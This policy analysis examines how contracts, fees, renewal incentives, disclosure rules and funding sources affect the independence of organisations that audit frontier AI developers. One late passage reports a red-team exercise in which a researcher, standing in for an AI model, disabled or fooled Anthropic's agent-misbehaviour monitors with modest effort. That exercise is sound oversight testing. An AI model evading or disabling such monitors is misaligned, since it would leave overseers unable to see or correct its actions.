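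A developer may also end the contract early. In Illinois, a developer that dismisses its auditor before the report is finished has no audit report to publish. It could do this after learning from interviews or a draft that the findings would be bad, then hire another auditor in time to meet the yearly deadline. The Illinois audit clause does not forbid this or require the developer to tell anyone. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit has the same weakness.

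A developer can also reward an auditor with free computing power, which METR already receives from AI companies. Computing credits given in return for a clean report would arguably be a "payment" under the Illinois rule. Early access to the next model probably would not be, although a specialist evaluator may value it more than the fee. A contract can reduce the problem by listing at the start all the access and computing power the audit needs and barring the auditor from using any of it for other projects.

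Finally, a developer can delay payment in a dispute over publication. Suppose half the fee is due when both sides agree on the public version of the report. The developer can object to a paragraph and wait while a small evaluator struggles to pay its staff. The developer might argue that it is protecting trade secrets and has not tied payment to the audit's results. The IESBA's international ethics code for accountants recognises long-overdue fees as a threat to independence, partly because an unpaid auditor can resemble a lender to its client.

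Separating payment from publication would help. Anthropic's framework would let evaluators publish even their complaints about how the developer behaved during the review. Massachusetts would have the evaluator itself publish the reports from the evaluations held every 120 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would submit its finished report directly to the government, so a developer could not hold the report back by leaving the bill unpaid.

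### How much is a renewal worth?

An invented example shows how large the incentive from renewal can be. An auditor earns a flat $1 million a year from a developer. After this year's report, the developer will decide whether to keep the auditor for four more years. The chance of renewal is 90% if the report is clean and 50% if it is critical.

The auditor can expect 90% of $4 million, or $3.6 million, after a clean report and $2 million after a critical one. Even with a flat fee, it therefore has an expected reward of $1.6 million for leniency, which is more than the fee for the audit itself. A contractual bonus of $1.6 million for a clean report would plainly break the Illinois ban. Here the developer has promised nothing, and it may not even know that its decisions follow this pattern.

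The incentive may be smaller, because the $1.6 million is revenue, not profit. If the audit costs $800,000 a year to perform and the auditor can quickly move its staff to other work, losing the client would reduce its profit by only $200,000 a year. The expected reward for leniency is then $320,000. A small evaluator with no other work for its staff faces an incentive closer to $1.6 million, which is one reason to worry about auditors that depend on a single client.

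The same calculation shows why a maximum fee matters. If the developer paid $3 million a year for the same work, the auditor would make a yearly profit of $2.2 million, and its expected reward for leniency would rise from $320,000 to about $3.5 million. The auditor would have 11 times as much profit to lose, even though its fee would still not depend on its findings.

The prospect of consulting work adds to the auditor's reward for a clean report. If a $2 million consulting contract is 30% likely after a clean report and 5% likely after a critical one, the clean report is worth another $500,000 in expected income. Criticism may also put off the auditor's other clients. Suppose two other developers each pay it $1 million a year, and each becomes 10 percentage points less likely to keep it for the next four years after it criticises a competitor. The auditor then loses a further $800,000 in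 expected income, which no contract with the first developer can prevent.

Concern for its reputation, by contrast, gives an auditor a reason to be strict. Suppose the auditor would lose $10 million of business if outsiders discovered that it had gone easy on the developer. Strictness would then be the better financial choice only if the chance of discovery was above 16%. An auditor might expect to be caught that often if someone rechecks its work, but hardly ever if the evidence stays confidential.

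### Which contract terms would protect the auditor?

Suppose the contract in the example also makes half of this year's fee, $500,000, payable only when the developer approves the public report. There is a 30% chance that the developer withholds this money for good after a critical report, and no chance after a clean one. That adds $150,000 to the expected reward for leniency, bringing it to $1.75 million. The table compares possible protections by showing how much of this reward would remain under each, counting income rather than profit.

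| Terms | From renewal | From the withheld half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, half the fee due on approval | $1.6 million | $150,000 | $1.75 million |
| One-year contract, whole fee paid in advance | $1.6 million | None | $1.6 million |
| One-year contract, whole fee in escrow | $1.6 million | None | $1.6 million |
| Two more years guaranteed | $800,000 | $150,000 | $950,000 |
| Four more years promised, but the developer may leave at any time | $1.6 million | $150,000 | $1.75 million |
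| Four more years guaranteed, dismissal only for serious fault, fees in escrow | None | None | None |

Payment in advance protects only money already promised to the auditor, so it removes less than a tenth of the reward. It also leaves the developer with little recourse if the auditor does poor work or never finishes. Escrow solves that problem because the developer deposits the fee with a neutral third party, which releases it when the auditor delivers a report covering the agreed scope, whatever the conclusion. The third party must not need the developer's approval to release the fee, or the developer could again delay payment. Escrow would also protect an auditor whose report damaged the developer so badly that it could no longer pay.

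Multi-year terms have a much greater effect because the auditor comes up for renewal less often. Illinois requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor, which probably allows a five-year contract as long as there is an audit every year. But a long term gives the auditor little protection if the developer can end the contract on a month's notice. Limits on dismissal protect the auditor only until the contract ends, so a developer with a one-year contract can still drop its auditor after a year by declining to renew.

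Financial auditing offers some models for dismissal rules. Under EU law, a company may dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, and a disagreement over accounting treatment or audit procedures is not one of them. An American listed company must tell the SEC within four business days that its auditor has left, and describe any recent disagreements with the auditor. An AI rule could also require a dismissed auditor to send its unfinished findings to the regulator, so that a developer would gain little by replacing its auditor mid-audit.

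The developer could also be required to compensate an auditor it dismisses early. If it had to pay half of the remaining fees, the auditor would receive $2 million, and the reward from renewal would fall from $1.6 million to $800,000. Paying all the remaining fees would remove the reward as measured by income, but the auditor would then collect $4 million for no work, compared with a profit of $800,000 for staying, and would have a reason to provoke its own dismissal. Compensation should therefore cover only lost profit and the cost of finding other work for staff.

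A guaranteed term also postpones part of the problem until renewal. If the developer can rehire the same auditor for another five years, and a lenient final report still raises the chance of renewal by 40 percentage points, that leniency is worth an expected $2 million to the auditor. A single term with no reappointment would remove this incentive, but each developer would then need a new auditor every five years, and there are few auditors in the field.

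A long contract could also tie a developer to an auditor whose methods are out of date. Nobody can estimate in 2026 how much work an audit will take in 2031, so a fixed price might become too low to pay for a thorough job. A sensible contract would adjust the fee by a formula, for example according to how many models the developer releases, and would allow dismissal if the auditor lost a licence or missed its deadlines.

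A five-year contract that allows dismissal only for serious fault, with the fees in escrow, is the strongest of these arrangements, but few evaluators could negotiate one themselves. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. An organisation that cannot obtain more time is unlikely to obtain a five-year guarantee, so legislators or regulators would probably have to require such terms. The Massachusetts proposal comes closest. It would require auditors to be free from the developer's control "including through contractual safeguards", but it does not specify those safeguards.

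## What must an auditor disclose and certify before an audit is accepted?

An accounting firm that wants to audit an American listed company must first tell the company's board in writing about ties that might compromise its independence. Illinois has no equivalent rule for audits of AI developers, so these auditors need not report conflicts of interest until they deliver the finished audit. Proposed licensing schemes would collect information earlier, but much of it concerns an auditor's general funding and staff rather than its ties to the developer it will audit.

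### Disclosure before the engagement

The accounting duty comes from the PCAOB's Rule 3526, which took effect in 2008. Before accepting a company's first audit, a firm must describe all relationships that "may reasonably be thought to bear on independence" and send this description to the audit committee, a group of directors independent of the company's managers. The description must include ties to the company and to people who can influence its financial reports, such as the chief executive. The firm must then discuss with the committee how these ties could affect its independence, and keep a record of the discussion.

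The firm has to disclose relevant connections even when they don't violate the rules. Suppose one of its former partners became the company's finance chief three years ago. The one-year cooling-off period is over, so the firm may take the job, but the directors should know about the connection before they choose an auditor. They might ask for a team that never worked with the former partner, or hire another firm.

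A conflict of interest is easiest to fix before the audit begins. If a developer discovers one after ten weeks of auditing, replacing the auditor means paying a second fee and perhaps missing the yearly deadline, so both the developer and the auditor have a reason to treat the conflict as minor.

Legislators could easily adapt Rule 3526 to AI. The auditor could send its disclosure to an independent board committee like the one in the White House accord. The disclosure could include the auditor's ties to the people who run the developer's safety programme or decide when to release models.

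### What a full disclosure contains

Anthropic's June 2026 framework suggests that evaluators might have to disclose their funding, pay, shareholdings, conflicts of interest, board participation and employment. A full disclosure before a frontier audit would cover the audit organisation, the people on the team and those who supervise them. It would include:

- **Past engagements:** all work for the developer and its affiliates in recent years, including unpaid work and any tests the auditor designed.
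- **Funding sources:** each major client and donor, with its share of the auditor's income, and any donor whose wealth is mostly in AI companies.
- **Pay for this audit:** the fee, when it is due, any free computing power, and any other contract under discussion.
- **Holdings:** shares, options and loans that the organisation, team members or their households have in the developer, its affiliates or its competitors.
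- **Board seats:** the auditor's people on the developer's board, and the developer's people on the auditor's.
- **Staff histories:** who used to work for the developer, when and on what, and whether they signed an exit agreement that restricts what they can say about it.
- **Job offers:** any application, offer or conversation about working for the developer.

Auditors should also disclose any holdings in the developer's competitors, because these could make them too harsh. If an auditor owns shares in one developer, a damaging report on another might increase the value of those shares.

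Amounts and dates are as important as the categories. "We receive some funding from AI companies" could describe an evaluator that gets 1% of its income from the developer or one that gets 60%. The invented evaluator described earlier would have to state that 20% of its income comes from the developer and that one tester used to work for the developer and holds $100,000 of its shares.

Publishing every detail would invade employees' privacy. The evaluator could give exact figures to whoever reviews the disclosure while publishing only ranges, such as "between $50,000 and $150,000", without naming the employee. The process need not be expensive. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a small organisation could rely on detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations instead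 of a dedicated compliance team.

Kalkar and colleagues think that disclosure and recusal (taking a conflicted person off the work) can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. An evaluator might have campaigned for a ban on the kind of model it is testing, or believe that regulation will ruin the industry. It could reasonably disclose public campaigns and paid lobbying, but asking employees for their private opinions would be intrusive and would probably produce unreliable answers.

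### Who reviews the disclosure?

Under Rule 3526, directors review the disclosure on behalf of the company. This works reasonably well in financial auditing because the directors represent shareholders, who lose money if the accounts are false. An AI developer's shareholders have less to gain from a strict safety audit, since much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Directors may therefore overlook a tie that makes the auditor friendlier to the company, which a regulator has less reason to do.

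The FRONTIER Act would give a regulator this role for IVOs. IVOs would have to report their funding and revenue to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and carry out a "self-audit" of their personnel and leadership. They would also name any proposed subcontractors when they applied for a licence.

The July bill would not expressly require the Under Secretary to approve each pairing of an IVO with a developer. An IVO could get its licence in January and agree in June to assess a company whose head of safety is married to the IVO's lead assessor. The Under Secretary's rules could require notice of such a tie, but the bill itself would not.

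The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* is a bill that would create a voluntary licence for IVOs. Applicants would disclose their governance policies, sources of funding and policies for staying independent to the state attorney general, who would review them. Much would depend on this review, because a developer whose model had passed verification would gain a legal presumption against liability for the risks covered. Yet the bill has more precise rules for the council that would advise the attorney general than for IVOs. Council members could not own shares in AI companies, except through funds, or work for an AI developer until a year after leaving the council. For IVOs, the attorney general would have to judge whether their policies were good enough.

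California's AB 1405 requires auditors to give specified information to the state's Government Operations Agency when they register, and requires the agency to publish it on its website, according to the enacted text published by CalMatters. Auditors must display their registration numbers in their advertising, so potential clients can look them up. People can also report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which may help reveal ties the auditor did not disclose.

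The registry will probably be less informative about accounting firms, because licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting requirements. SB 813, the separate California law on IVOs, requires applicants to demonstrate their independence to the same agency. Kalkar and colleagues report that a pilot programme in Connecticut lets the state choose up to five IVOs.

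The EU has not settled what outside evaluators must show. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications of evaluators working under the Code of Practice. The EU already has clearer rules for the scientific panel that advises its AI Office. Under a European Union regulation (2025), applicants to the panel must submit a declaration of interest with their application. The declaration covers anything that might reasonably be seen as compromising the applicant's independence, including relevant circumstances of close family members. The AI Office can dismiss an expert who does not comply. These rules do not apply to auditors hired by developers, but they could serve as a model.

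### Refusal, safeguards and late discoveries

A reviewer who finds a conflict can reject the auditor, remove the conflicted person, add a safeguard or accept the risk. The choice should depend on how closely the tie relates to the audit. If a junior tester used to work in the developer's sales department, disclosure is probably enough. If the lead auditor is discussing a job with the developer, someone else should lead the audit. If the audit organisation designed the safeguards it would be auditing, a different organisation should examine them. A reviewer who accepts a conflict should record the reasons so that a regulator can check them.

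One option in Anthropic's framework would let an agency reject a finished evaluation. If the evaluator was not "sufficiently disinterested", the agency could treat this as a violation and seek a fine or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to check an evaluator's disclosures before hiring it. But a developer that had checked in good faith might learn only after the evaluation that the agency did not consider the evaluator disinterested enough. An agency could avoid this by ruling on a proposed evaluator in advance.

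New conflicts can also arise during the work. Suppose that six weeks into an audit, the developer offers the audit's deputy leader a job. AB 1405 forbids her to negotiate or accept the offer while she is taking part in a covered audit. She should tell her employer at once, and someone else should recheck her recent conclusions. If the board first learns of the offer from the final report, it can do little except accept the audit or pay for another.

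Rule 3526 requires auditors to describe their relationships in writing at least once a year, which may be too slow for an AI audit that lasts ten weeks. The European Union requires members of its scientific panel to update their declarations whenever circumstances change. Ohio's IVOs would have to give written notice of material changes to their methods and governance plans, but they could apparently wait until their yearly report to disclose a new funder. The attorney general would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a material change compromised its independence, but might not learn of the change for months.

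The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness. An IVO would correct earlier findings in supplemental reports, but the Act does not list a new conflict certificate among the contents of those reports. The Under Secretary could fix this by requiring IVOs to report changes in their funding, holdings and staff within a few days.

### The signed statement in the report

A conflict certificate states the auditor's conclusion that it meets the independence rules. A disclosure describes the auditor's ties, so readers can check that conclusion, at least in part, instead of having to trust it.

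The FRONTIER Act would require a certificate from IVOs. The partner leading the assessment, or an equivalent officer, would sign each report and certify four things:

- The report is accurate and omits nothing material.
- The IVO was qualified to do the work.
- The IVO is free from conflicts of interest, as defined by regulation.
- The assessment followed the Under Secretary's rules.

An IVO would renew the certificate with each report. It would remain responsible for the certificate even if subcontractors did part of the work.

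For the yearly compliance audit, the same U.S. House bill would instead require the report to disclose the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts and, as in Illinois, any conflicts among the people involved. The lead auditor would sign to certify the audit's results, but not that the team had no conflicts. A team with a conflict can therefore produce a valid report under either text, as long as it discloses the conflict and does not break the ban on financial interests.

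Readers might learn more from the compliance audit's list of conflicts than from the IVO's certificate, although the IVO has the more powerful role. The public version of an IVO's report could also leave out personal information if publishing it would clearly invade someone's privacy. The bill has no such exception for compliance audits, though developers could redact information to comply with other laws.

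California requires the auditor's report to the audited company to include a signed and dated statement that the auditor followed AB 1405. Because that law includes independence standards, the statement indirectly certifies independence. The EU's Digital Services Act requires audit reports on the largest online platforms to include a declaration of interests.

Financial auditors have to be more explicit. Under Rule 3526, a firm must affirm to its client's audit committee every year, in writing, that it is independent. In 2019 PCAOB staff said that a firm that has broken an independence rule but believes it can still judge the client fairly may not simply affirm its independence. It should describe the breach and say that it would be independent except for that breach. European law requires auditors of listed companies and banks to confirm each year that the firm and the partners and managers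 conducting the audit are independent.

The table compares when auditors must disclose their ties and who receives the information.

| Rule or proposal | What the auditor provides | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB Rule 3526 | Relevant relationships; later, a written affirmation of independence | Before the first engagement, then at least yearly | Client's audit committee |
| Illinois SB 315 | Conflicts among audit staff | In the finished report | Developer, then state officials and the public after redactions |
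| FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | Conflicts among audit staff and procedures for managing them | In the finished report | Developer, then federal officials and the public after redactions |
| FRONTIER Act: IVO licence | Funding, revenue and results of a staff self-audit | Under licensing rules not yet written | Under Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act: IVO report | Certificate of freedom from conflicts | At least every six months | Under Secretary and developer, then the public after redactions |
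| California AB 1405 | Registration details; signed statement of compliance | At registration; in the finished report | State and public; audited company |
| Ohio HB 628 | Funding sources and independence policies; later changes | With the licence application; in a yearly report | Attorney general; the yearly report also goes to the legislature and state auditor |
| Anthropic's framework | Certification of independence, possibly with supporting disclosures | Before qualification or licensing | Not specified |

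Of these texts, only Rule 3526 clearly requires an auditor to make written disclosures to a particular client before accepting its audit. Anthropic's framework would require certification before an evaluator could become qualified, so an evaluator might certify its general independence before it knew which developers it would assess. The FRONTIER Act's certificate is specific to the assessment, but it comes with the report. A report without it would not meet the bill's requirements, so an IVO that could not truthfully sign might have to abandon months of work.

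Legislators could combine these approaches. An auditor could disclose its general funding when it applies for a licence and its ties to a developer before agreeing to audit that developer, then sign a certificate covering the whole engagement when it delivers the report.

### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have also set rules for themselves. Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, published in December 2025, for the AI Evaluator Forum. *AI Evaluator Forum*, the launch announcement from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes the forum as a network of independent evaluation organisations working in the public interest.

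Kalkar and colleagues explain that, under AEF-1, people should not take part in an evaluation if they or an immediate family member hold direct equity in the company being evaluated. This is stricter than the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, which bars only lead auditors from holding shares. Under AEF-1, the hypothetical evaluator would have to take its tester with $100,000 of shares off the audit.

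To apply this rule, an evaluator must ask its staff about their own and their families' holdings before assigning them to an evaluation. This gives AEF-1 an advantage over the Illinois act, under which a team member's shares might become known only in the final report. Recusal also means readers do not have to guess how much a tester's shares affected the results. But a rule about personal shareholdings does not cover an organisation's dependence on one developer's fees or a tester's hope of being hired.

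An evaluator that ignores AEF-1 can still sell its services. In every model assessment, SecureBio follows principles that expand on AEF-1. Under its own conflict-of-interest policy, METR tries to mitigate conflicts and discloses any remaining ones in its assessment reports.

### Does disclosure make advice more honest?

The best-known evidence against relying on disclosure comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore. They asked volunteers, called "estimators", to guess the value of jars of coins. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance, then received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it closely. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimators were accurate. In two other groups, advisers earned more when the estimators guessed high, and in one of these the researchers told the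 estimators about this incentive.

Advisers who benefited from accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who benefited from high guesses suggested about $20 when their incentive was secret and about $24 when the estimators knew about it. Estimators discounted the advice more after disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18, and they earned less than estimators who did not know about the conflict.

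After warning listeners about a conflict of interest, advisers may feel morally free to slant their advice, and they may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say. Similarly, an auditor that has listed its consulting contracts on the first page might feel more comfortable giving the developer the benefit of the doubt on a borderline result.

The advisers in this experiment had no professional standards to follow and no reputation to protect, whereas an auditor may have to defend its work to a regulator. But readers of an audit may find it even harder to adjust for bias. A reader who learns that a developer supplies 20% of an auditor's income cannot tell whether the money led the auditor to overlook one weakness, several or none.

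In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow it. Rejecting the advice could look like an accusation that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure was weaker when someone else disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private. This pressure matters more for directors who meet the auditor in person than for the public reading an audit report. A board committee should therefore discuss a proposed auditor's conflicts after the auditor has left the room.

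Disclosure had better results in other experiments. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to avoid it, and their advice improved. In the 2005 experiment, the researchers had assigned the incentives, so advisers could not avoid them. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found in 2009 that disclosure reduced bias when investors could also punish advisers for misleading them.

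These experiments suggest that disclosure is more useful before an audit than after it. A tester who expects to report her shares next month can sell them or ask for another assignment. If she doesn't have to disclose them until the final report, it is too late to avoid the conflict, and disclosure may do little more than ease her conscience. The experiments used small sums and simple tasks, so they cannot show how large either effect would be in a real audit. They still give legislators a reason to require that disclosures be used to decide who does the work.

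### Why a certificate depends on the definition of a conflict

An auditor can sign a truthful certificate and still depend heavily on the developer. Suppose the hypothetical evaluator, which gets 20% of its income from the developer, replaces the tester who owns shares. If the rules count only ownership stakes as conflicts, it can then certify that it has none. It could not do so if the rules also counted any client that supplies more than 15% of its income, though its incentives would be the same.

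The FRONTIER Act leaves this definition to the Under Secretary, who could narrow it and make certificates easier to sign. The public might not notice, because the certificate would look the same.

Under Anthropic's framework, an independent evaluator has no financial interest in the developer, and the individuals conducting the review have no "major" conflicts. The framework does not define "major". An evaluator that relied on one developer's fees might qualify if its employees had no personal conflicts. The framework does suggest disclosing funding and pay, which would help an agency identify such reliance. But legislators should not leave the definition to developers such as Anthropic, which would be subject to the resulting rules.

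A certificate also depends on what the signer knows. The FRONTIER Act would bar an IVO from "knowingly" making a material misrepresentation in a report, so a lead partner who never asked team members about their shares might sign a false certificate without breaking that rule. The self-audit requirement could prevent this if the Under Secretary required IVOs to question every team member before each assessment and record their answers.

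The certificate would be more useful if it stated the definition of a conflict that the auditor applied and listed the ties the auditor considered but did not count as conflicts. For example, an auditor could certify that neither it nor any team member owned shares in the developer, then add that the developer supplied 20% of the auditor's income. A reader who thought 20% was too much could then discount the report, even if the regulator had set the limit at 30%.

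## How independent are the organisations that evaluate frontier models today?

METR, the best-known evaluator of frontier models, refuses fees from AI companies. But it can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and the developer usually decides how much confidential evidence the public can see. Other evaluators take fees from developers, money from investors or grants from a small group of philanthropists. Outsiders know about these arrangements mainly because some evaluators choose to disclose them.

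### Where the money comes from

Developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, mapped every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the reports developers publish with new models. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 by outsiders, or roughly two per system card. The same outside organisations appear in several developers' cards, and some get money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. Their funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it is more concentrated than would be expected by chance. The study would miss any payment that neither the evaluator nor the funder disclosed.

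Most specialist evaluators are nonprofits. CNBC (2026) names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce among the small groups whose support Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking. A nonprofit has no shareholders, but it can depend on one donor as heavily as a commercial auditor depends on its largest client.

This income can be unsteady. Redwood Research, which worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, saw its revenue fall from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box based on tax filings. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. At that rate of spending, they would last a little over two more years. The filing does not explain the fall in revenue, and one large grant meant to cover several years could produce the same pattern. Even so, an organisation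 that depends so heavily on its next grant has good reason to care what its main funder thinks. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, has given Redwood about $25 million.

Vals AI is a for-profit company that builds tests of how well AI models do industry-specific tasks. It grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. The funding should make it less reliant on any one customer for now, but investors expect a return, and AI developers are obvious customers for its tests.

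Large consulting firms can charge developers directly. Anthropic pays for the embedded evaluators that Accenture supplies from Faculty, its specialist AI business. Accenture could survive losing this contract far more easily than a small nonprofit could survive losing its main donor. However, a harsh evaluation could damage Accenture's other business with Anthropic.

Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, get their money from taxpayers, so a developer can't threaten their income. Their governments may still want AI companies to invest in the country, and could press an institute to soften its criticism of them. Some private evaluators also receive public money. METR lists the UK institute among its donors and earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on risks of losing control of AI.

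### METR's $71 million

METR's *Updates* announced on 14 August 2026 that the organisation had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. That is about five times the $13.6 million in contributions that CNBC found in METR's tax filing for 2024, but donors may pay commitments over several years, and the filing covers only one. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for its work from that philanthropic initiative. This is more than the total contributions METR reported for 2024, so at least part of it must belong to other years. Spread over three years, the $71 million would come to about $24 million a year, still well above the 2024 level.

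METR's list of donors includes the Audacious Project, people at the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. Having many donors should protect METR from pressure by any one of them, but the list gives no amounts, so a reader can't tell whether the largest donor supplies 5% of METR's income or 50%.

METR will not accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies, or at their direction. The donations it receives and the free computing power it gets from the companies would probably not disqualify it in Illinois, where the ban covers only a financial interest. With its new funding, METR could perhaps pay for more of its own computing power, which would reduce its reliance on the companies. It would still depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model.

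### The charge of dependence on Anthropic's friends

Critics say that the philanthropists who pay for independent evaluation are too close to Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* makes the most detailed version of this argument, about Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient recommends grants mainly on behalf of Good Ventures, the philanthropic organisation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. The article finds no evidence that his job has influenced Coefficient's grants, but objects that no mechanism exists to prevent such influence.

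The article's figures for Coefficient are inconsistent. It first says that Coefficient and its predecessor have directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, or 30% to 40% of all tracked funding. Later it gives the same $336 million as Coefficient's spending on all causes since 2011. It also calls a possible $37.8 billion in pledges by Anthropic's founders "roughly seven times" that sum, when the pledges would be more than 100 times as large. The $336 million is more plausibly the AI safety figure, since the "seven times" comparison implies that Coefficient's total giving is about $5 billion. But the 30% to 40% share is best treated as a rough estimate.

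Open Philanthropy made $28 million of recorded grants for technical AI safety in 2024, and 68% of that went to evaluations and benchmarks, according to a forum post that counted the grants. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* confirms that these figures match the post. The evaluation and benchmark share is about $19 million, more than the total contributions METR received that year. Only part of this money bears on the independence of auditors, because someone who builds a benchmark does not necessarily review any company's conduct.

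The charge is weak against METR. METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, but the article itself says METR has since deliberately diversified its funding. METR's published list of funders names neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures, though it ends with "many others".

METR also acknowledges support recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn backs. Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and, according to the article, observes its board meetings. METR's ban on donations from company employees, as worded, would not exclude an investor who may profit from Anthropic's success. Tallinn has spent heavily on reducing AI risk, so he may well want Anthropic examined strictly. The sums could also be too small to matter, and publishing the amount would let readers judge that.

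Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, the nonprofit that rates developers' safety frameworks. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and has advised on its rating method. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first of the 12 companies it assesses, but has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. These downgrades suggest that SaferAI's staff feel free to criticise Anthropic, but they can't show whether Anthropic ranks first because it is safer or because the method favours its practices. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy, a gap that would be easy to fix.

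Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) makes a more political version of the charge. It points out that METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose leader, Paul Christiano, once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and worked with him at OpenAI. It also objects to METR's connections to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. Shared beliefs do not give METR a stake in Anthropic's profits. Many effective altruists fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, so their influence could make an evaluator too harsh as easily as too lenient. The article's stronger point is that Anthropic chose METR for the work, because a developer can pick an evaluator whose outlook it likes.

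The funders have accepted part of the criticism. Coefficient published a post titled "AI safety and security need more funders", and Karnofsky has acknowledged that many of its employees are socially integrated into the AI safety community. METR founder Beth Barnes wrote in a post appealing for donations that the organisation is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

The problem could become much larger. Anthropic's seven co-founders announced in January 2026 that they would give away 80% of their wealth, and a stock market listing would make that wealth easier to spend. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, asks what happens when an AI company's workforce becomes the main source of money for the groups meant to oversee it. METR's ban would stop a co-founder from donating to METR directly, but it is less clear whether the ban would cover a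 grant from a general AI safety fund that the co-founder financed but that chose METR independently. To enforce the ban strictly, METR would have to ask its funders where their money came from.

### Shared careers

Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and used to work in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with enough expertise to evaluate AI will probably have crossed paths with the people they are evaluating. In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR tries to balance "required skills and potential bias". This wording suggests that METR will sometimes accept a tie if the person is hard to replace.

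Evaluators also compete for staff mainly with developers. Barnes explained that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at a frontier developer, and that its fundraising limits how well it can compete with the companies' rapidly rising pay. A poorly paid tester has more reason to seek a job at the company she is testing, and may therefore be reluctant to write a damaging report about it. Donations help independence indirectly by allowing evaluators to pay their staff more.

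Some evaluators already work inside the companies for short periods. One METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour, and METR published the results in March 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher acted in place of an AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The researcher's notes would have revealed the plan almost at once if the monitors had covered them too. An outsider testing only the finished product could not have found this. Working alongside a company's staff for three weeks carries some risk of becoming too close to them to stay impartial, but the evidence justified that risk here. Evaluators who stay for years would need stronger precautions.

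### Who decides what the public sees?

Evaluators fear losing access if they offend a developer. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's auditor registry law, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She asked what they leave unsaid as a result. This evidence is second-hand and includes no example of a report that an evaluator softened. But evaluators have little reason to invent the worry, since admitting it makes their own work look weaker.

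Between February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and review confidential evidence for its first Frontier Risk Report. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states at the start that, except where it says otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

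METR could not give the same assurance in November. From 12 August to 29 October, it had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, sets out the terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings relied on the redacted material, and it was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk.

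Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal. It also reported that its own researchers disagreed about what the evidence meant, which makes the missing material more important because readers can't judge which of them was right.

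Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that METR had "complete independence" to form its conclusions, but that Anthropic had "redacted a lot". He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

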